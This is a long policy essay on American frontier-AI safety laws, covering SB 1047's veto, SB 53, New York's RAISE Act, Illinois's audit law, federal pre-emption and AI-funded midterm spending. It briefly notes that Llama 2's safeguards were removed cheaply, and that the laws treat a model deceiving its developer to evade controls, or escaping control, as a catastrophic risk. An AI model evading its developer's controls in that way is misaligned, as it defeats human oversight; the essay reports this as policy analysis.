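Meta, OpenAI and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, opposed the bill, as did eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi criticised it separately. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose huge set of labelled images had advanced the field, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse of their models. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Her claim was partly right, because the bill covered harm that a model "materially enabled" as well as harm it caused directly, so a developer could have been liable for a catastrophe that someone else caused.

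But the developer would have been liable only if it had also broken one of its duties under the bill, such as the duty to take reasonable care. To judge whether it had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would not have counted. Negligence law already holds people responsible for some foreseeable misuse by others, so the principle was less novel than the opponents suggested. Some opponents also warned that developers could go to prison. The perjury clause had given them grounds for this, but the final bill contained only civil penalties.

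The most serious dispute was over open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Li argued that a mandatory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from these models, because the original developer might shut down software they relied on. But the bill's final text required a developer to shut down only the copies it controlled. Llama 3.1, Meta's most powerful open model at the time, was also too small for the bill to cover.

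Meta had a better objection. A company can't control a model after releasing its weights, and anyone can cheaply remove its safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a future model could help someone make a weapon once its safeguards were gone, its developer might have been unable to release the weights legally under SB 1047.

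Supporters of the bill could reply that nobody should release such a model, and I think that is right for a model that really could help kill thousands of people. But no one knew which tests would satisfy a court, so a cautious company might have stopped releasing weights long before its models became that dangerous. Open models also let outsiders do safety research and make it harder for a few firms to control the technology. The bill's list of factors for judging reasonable care did not mention these benefits.

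The bill's final wording may not have covered the $200 attack. It made developers responsible for certain altered copies of their models, but it defined a fine-tuned copy as one that had cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap changes that everyone was arguing about. It was probably a drafting mistake, since the developer's protocol still had to address the risk that someone would remove the safeguards, but a court would have had to decide how to read it.

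The members of Congress complained that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. It did little about those harms, but legislators could still have passed other laws against them, and Newsom signed over a dozen AI bills that same month. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. This was a reasonable preference, but Congress had set none in the 15 months since Sam Altman had asked it to introduce licensing.

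### The veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. In August the amended version passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the claim that California had no role in the matter. He objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people a "false sense of security" because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on how a model was used, so strict standards applied to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

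The first objection has some merit. DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later, would have cost about $5 million to train at $2 per chip-hour, and the agency had no power to lower the $100 million threshold to cover it. But a law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers.

The objection about uses is weaker. Rules on use work well for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, because regulators can make the bank follow them. They don't work for someone trying to build a weapon, so whoever supplies the model has to take the precautions. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's reply that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

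Newsom's message did not mention open models, although earlier that month he had told a conference he was worried about a "chilling effect" on them.

### The second attempt

Newsom appointed a group of experts, including Li, to advise on a better approach. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report, which favoured transparency. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. Nick Beckstead, who had written the 2014 chapter on existential risk with Toby Ord, helped to found the third, the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

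SB 53 has both features that Newsom had objected to. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever people use them for, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It may therefore miss even more than SB 1047 would have, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would be exempt from those duties.

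SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and to follow that framework (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). If the developer changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law leaves out SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement, and its rules for computing clusters.

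New York retreated in a similar way, but faster. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by Assemblymember Alex Bores that prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's text. She signed it in December after agreeing on changes with Bores, and the amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows SB 53.

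Illinois used the same model for SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act restores one requirement from SB 1047, the yearly independent audit.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
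| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Same as California |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, and register with the state and help pay for enforcement | Same as New York, and undergo a yearly independent audit |
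| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Liability for a catastrophe | No new liability; other laws still apply | Same | Same |

In all three states, a developer must warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

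The law firm Skadden warns of a patchwork of state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard (2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). The second description seems more accurate for now, because a company can comply everywhere by following the strictest version of each duty. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few developers could realistically avoid them.

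### Who checks the companies

In Illinois, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company has to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own framework require. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". A company can therefore pass the audit even if its framework is too weak.

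Two California laws that Newsom signed in September 2026 could eventually provide an outside standard. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 covers how they should assess AI systems. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill in which a new commission would write two kinds of standard, one for checking that a system complies with state law and a more demanding one for systems that go well beyond it.

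The July version did not make companies liable merely for missing a standard. California is preparing standards for audits but still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. Illinois currently requires audits but has no state safety standard. An Illinois auditor could use California's standards as a guide, but would have no power to fail a company for falling short of them.

### Why some companies changed sides

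Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill as it went through the legislature. The attack on Hugging Face began five days after Pritzker signed the bill, so it can't explain their support.

The simplest explanation is that the new laws require much less. Most leading companies already published a safety framework, so compliance mostly means paperwork. The maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework, and a far smaller share for the largest. Under SB 1047, a company that caused a catastrophe could have owed both damages and a fine that rose with the cost of its model.

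The laws also have some advantages for companies. A company that already tests its models loses little when its rivals have to do the same, and similar laws in several states are easier to follow than different ones. All three laws would let a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by complying with an equivalent future federal standard, though Illinois would accept only a standard that also requires independent audits.

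Some opponents did not change their minds. Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that SB 53 made allowances for start-ups but still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI. Trade groups opposed the Illinois bill over liability, standards and the effect on open models, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The final text gives little basis for the liability concern, since it creates no right for victims to sue.

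The dispute over liability has continued separately. SB 1047 would have made careless developers pay for a catastrophe. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), introduced in February, would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

### Defeat or victory?

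SB 1047 did not become law, but people in the two communities can reasonably say that later state laws adopted its framework. Before 2024 no American state required an AI company to explain how it would prevent a catastrophe. Three now do, and all three define catastrophic risk to include a model escaping its developer's control, an idea that critics had called science fiction.

In some respects the new laws go further than SB 1047. The attorney general can fine a company for failing to publish its framework, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53 counts the operations used for both training and later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay below 10^26 by splitting the work into stages. Large developers must also report regularly on risks from models they use internally, which Europe's law may not cover.

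The opposing view is that industry reduced the rules to disclosure, and the treatment of incidents supports it. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to report any incident in which a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, most incidents count only if someone is hurt or property losses reach a billion dollars. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

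Because the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack. That argument would have been much harder to make under SB 1047.

The new disclosure laws also give developers a reason to promise less. A company can be fined for breaking its commitments but decides for itself what to commit to, so promising stricter safeguards increases its risk of a fine. Public criticism and competition for staff may discourage weak frameworks, but Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy showed that a company can withdraw even a prominent promise and survive the criticism.

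I think the second reading describes the laws better, because they leave out the duty of care that would have let a court overrule a developer's judgement. The first still explains why the communities kept supporting them. Legislators can tighten a reporting law later, as Illinois did when it added audits, which is easier once officials know which companies are covered and have read their reports. Compulsory testing would also need auditors, and the states have begun to create a market for them. These steps won't matter much if Congress overrides the state laws before the first Illinois audits begin in 2028.

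## Federal pre-emption and the 2026 midterm elections

Congress could pre-empt the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. In 2025 and 2026, technology companies and the Trump administration tried to pre-empt state AI laws. By the midterm elections of November 2026, supporters and opponents of regulation were spending tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress.

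### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. He lost after Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise with him because she wanted to protect state laws on children's safety online and on copying musicians' voices. Child-safety groups wanted states to be free to regulate chatbots, unions were worried about jobs, and populist Republicans such as Steve Bannon distrusted the technology companies.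 AI safety groups joined them because they wanted bills like SB 53 to survive. They helped, but the moratorium might well have failed without them.

The alliance could also split if a federal bill overrode state laws on catastrophic risk but left child-safety laws alone, because child-safety advocates would lose their main reason to oppose it.

### Fifty rulebooks

The best argument for pre-emption is that a company serving the whole country can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example at a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. He added that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw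 from difficult states.

Broadband Breakfast reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. CCIA's economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this (94%) is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about growth rather than on the cost of complying with different laws.

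The argument is weakest for frontier safety laws, since the three states have largely copied one another. The main reply is that Congress has passed no substitute for the state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said at the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but that states had stepped in because it had not acted. Most people who worry about extinction are not especially attached to states' rights, and many would gladly trade the state laws for a strong federal one.

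### Pressure without a statute

Republican leaders failed to get pre-emption into the annual defence act in late 2025, so Trump tried to achieve it without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the steps. On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a statement that existing federal regulation overrides conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act.

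Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to cancel a state's law. His legal argument is strong, but the administration can influence states without winning in court. Colorado replaced its act with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, before any judge had ruled.

Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told the state Senate's Republican leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then ran against a sitting Republican senator in the June primary and won with 69.5% of the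 vote. Defying the White House on AI didn't prevent him from winning, though the result doesn't show that Republican voters shared his fears about the technology.

Administration officials also attacked the people behind the laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called it "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He and his allies portrayed effective altruists as the network behind the campaign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which spares smaller companies from most of its duties, and that many of Anthropic's customers were start-ups. His reply answers the complaint about start-ups better than the suspicion of capture. But Sacks exaggerated the company's power, since many of those 1,134 bills concerned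 deepfakes, chatbots and other subjects that mattered to people who had never heard of effective altruism.

### Carrick Flynn and FTX

The two communities had first tried to elect someone to Congress in 2022. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute and at CSET, ran in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon and promised to prevent the next pandemic. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for most of the advertising through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.

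The super PAC spent more than $10 million, which comes to more than $750 for each of the about 13,000 votes Flynn received. He won 18% of the vote and finished a distant second to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Flynn had never held office and had lived outside Oregon for years, and his rivals made the money an issue. They protested together when a super PAC aligned with the Democratic leadership spent another $1 million on him.

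FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to pay for investments and political donations, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His charitable fund had promised well over $100 million to projects the communities cared about. Its staff, led by Nick Beckstead, resigned within days, and some projects lost money they were counting on. Opponents could now associate every proposal from effective altruists with a fraud. The communities also learned that relying on one recently made fortune was risky, though their next large political effort relied heavily on money from an AI company.

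### Two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a plan copied from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake had spent heavily against a few critics in 2024 to deter other politicians from criticizing the industry. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), one of Leading the Future's two directors had been Fairshake's spokesman. The group wanted light national rules that would override state laws. It had one arm for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit that could run issue advertisements without naming its donors.

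Public First followed a few months later, with the same structure. Its founders, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the rival networks both accept some rules and want to protect children online, and they disagree most about pre-emption.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
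|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($40 million to a linked non-profit, not for use in elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
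| Most expensive defeat | Darline Graham, South Carolina | Alex Bores, New York |

The spending and win totals come from Bloomberg, as published by NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time, so its final total could be from 39 to 43.

Estimates of the spending differ. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks' totals add up to $117 million. The figures differ partly because the tracker leaves out state races, such as the Florida governor's race. The networks' totals may also include issue advertisements.

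Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee reported receipts of about $76 million up to 14 October in its official filing, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. The committee had passed $47 million of this to other committees, so counting both the transfer and those committees' later spending would count the same money twice. The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

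### New York's 12th district

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in official records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the race of Alex Bores alone. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was seeking a Democratic nomination in Manhattan. Later counts put the spending at about $8 million against him and $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

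Leading the Future had targeted an author of an AI law and he had lost, as the Fairshake plan called for. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the district was going to choose someone who favoured regulation either way. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, which is reason enough to think he could have won without the advertisements. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047, had an interest in playing down Leading the Future's influence. He noted that the group did not celebrate, and took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)).

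The result is at least as awkward for Public First. Its side spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice the $8 million spent against him, and he still lost. Anyone who attributes his defeat to the opposing money has to explain why the larger sum didn't prevent it. The two campaigns may have offset each other, or neither may have made much difference.

The attack hurt Leading the Future. Leicht had warned in *Failing the Future* in April that it was raising the profile of a fairly moderate politician and bringing him donations. Leicht thought other moderates might conclude that fighting the industry was a good way to attract publicity and money. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

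Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, did win the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had criticised SB 1047. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost ten years and was well known for his work on housing. Unlike Flynn, he and Bores both had a record in office. Their different results show that a candidate who wrote an AI law can still win in a Democratic city, but they don't show much about how either network's spending affects elections.

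Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado is better evidence. He took a competitive seat from a Republican, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that he made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. But many Democrats with no record on AI also won competitive seats that night.

### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but a group can have a high win rate simply by supporting people who were going to win. Suppose that 36 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats, with a 98% chance each, and the other 12 had even odds. Without any help, they could have expected

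(36 × 0.98) + (12 × 0.5) ≈ 41 wins,

which is what the network got. The division between safe and competitive seats is invented, but it shows that a record of 41 out of 48 is compatible with the money having no effect at all. A fair test would compare each result with what forecasters expected before the network spent anything.

Results in the competitive races suggest that the spending had little effect. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in a state that Trump won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent more than $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates who lost, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million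 against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Both lost, though Flint might have lost anyway, given the other results that night.

A network can have other reasons to support candidates who are certain to win, since they can vote on AI bills next year and may take a donor's call. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. The advertisement could help him win and make him grateful to the donors without telling voters what the donors wanted.

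Campaign spending does not reliably win a candidate's support, however. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million in Florida on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor after coming out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, also wants federal "guardrails".

Public First's best claim to have changed a result may be in a North Carolina primary. Valerie Foushee, who helps lead the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly beat a progressive challenger after one of Public First's committees spent more than $1.6 million supporting her. Money is more likely to matter in a close primary, where voters can't choose by party. That may be why both networks spent so much on primaries and so little afterwards. Sledge explained the industry's caution in the general election differently, saying its super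 PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become.

### What were people voting about?

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The second figure combines two subjects, so a voter angry about a nearby data centre and one who feared extinction would have given the same answer.

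Most of the other evidence points to data centres and jobs. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which concerned land, water and electricity rather than loss of control of AI. Democrats in Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin campaigned on unease about data centres. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and people were furious about the cost of living and the war in Iran (The Straits Times' *US midterms*), so the Democrats would probably have won the House even without the data centre issue.

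Catastrophic risk did come up. Jon Ossoff, who kept his Senate seat in Georgia, used his victory speech to describe technology bosses who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by opposing local data centres, and also called for a pause in AI development. Bloomberg reported that a series of AI-enabled hacks had made people more worried during the year. Some voters who were first concerned about their electricity bills may have come to share the communities' fears, but there is no good measure of how many.

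Legislators will first try to satisfy whichever concern was stronger. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from some of the cost of powering data centres. Data centres may now draw Congress's attention away from extinction risk, much as critics used to complain that talk of extinction drew it away from harms people already suffered.

### Anthropic's money

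People who want stricter rules can still object to an AI company funding the campaign. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among a small group of companies and investors that gave over $180 million to super PACs and secretive non-profits before the midterms. It argues that such money lets a few people with a direct interest in AI law choose the lawmakers. Anthropic disclosed its gifts, but the recipient, the non-profit Public First Action, doesn't publish its donors' names. Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but outsiders can't verify this.

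Anthropic first answered that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)). That explains why it donated, and a group that refused all such money would have had little chance of competing with Leading the Future. But it doesn't make the arrangement healthy, because Leading the Future's donors can justify their next donation in the same way.

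Anthropic also stipulated that the non-profit could not spend the donation on elections. This restriction is weak because, if Anthropic's $40 million pays for research and advertisements about issues, Public First can use other donors' money for candidates.

The best defence of Anthropic is that it is asking for rules it would have to obey. Companies seldom spend $40 million in support of their own regulation, and a law requiring audits and incident reports would give outsiders some power over Anthropic. But the company already does much of what those rules require, so complying would cost it little. The test of its motives is whether it supports rules that would hurt its own business, such as the outside testing and speed limits that Amodei proposed in the autumn.

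The question will become more important as AI companies sell shares to the public. Leicht expects Anthropic and OpenAI employees who sympathise with AI safety to spend heavily on politics once they can sell their stock. The Democratic National Committee has already proposed requiring candidates in its 2028 presidential primary to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups in order to join official debates. The rule would apply to both networks.

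### The new Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the Congress that meets in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The main frontier AI bill had already shifted toward their positions. It began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits twice a year. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). An AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter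 against the freeze.

In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and enforce their general laws.

On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor" pre-emption. A state could keep a law that protected people more than the federal one, but the federal law would override weaker state laws. Her version would also require companies to disclose when they use AI to help build its successors, and to have this work audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would make a federal law much less attractive to companies, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Courts would also have to decide which of two different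 laws protects people more.

Any bill the House passes will need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Trump has said he will never "stifle" AI, and he prefers the voluntary accord he signed with the companies in September. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which is 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives than the Democrats have.

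Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, mentioned the 60 votes needed in the Senate as a warning to people who want regulation, but Congress also needs those votes to override the state laws. Deadlock in Washington suited the industry when no state regulated frontier AI. But from January, when New York and Illinois join California in enforcing their laws, it will leave the largest American developers under state rules that the industry spent two years trying to prevent.
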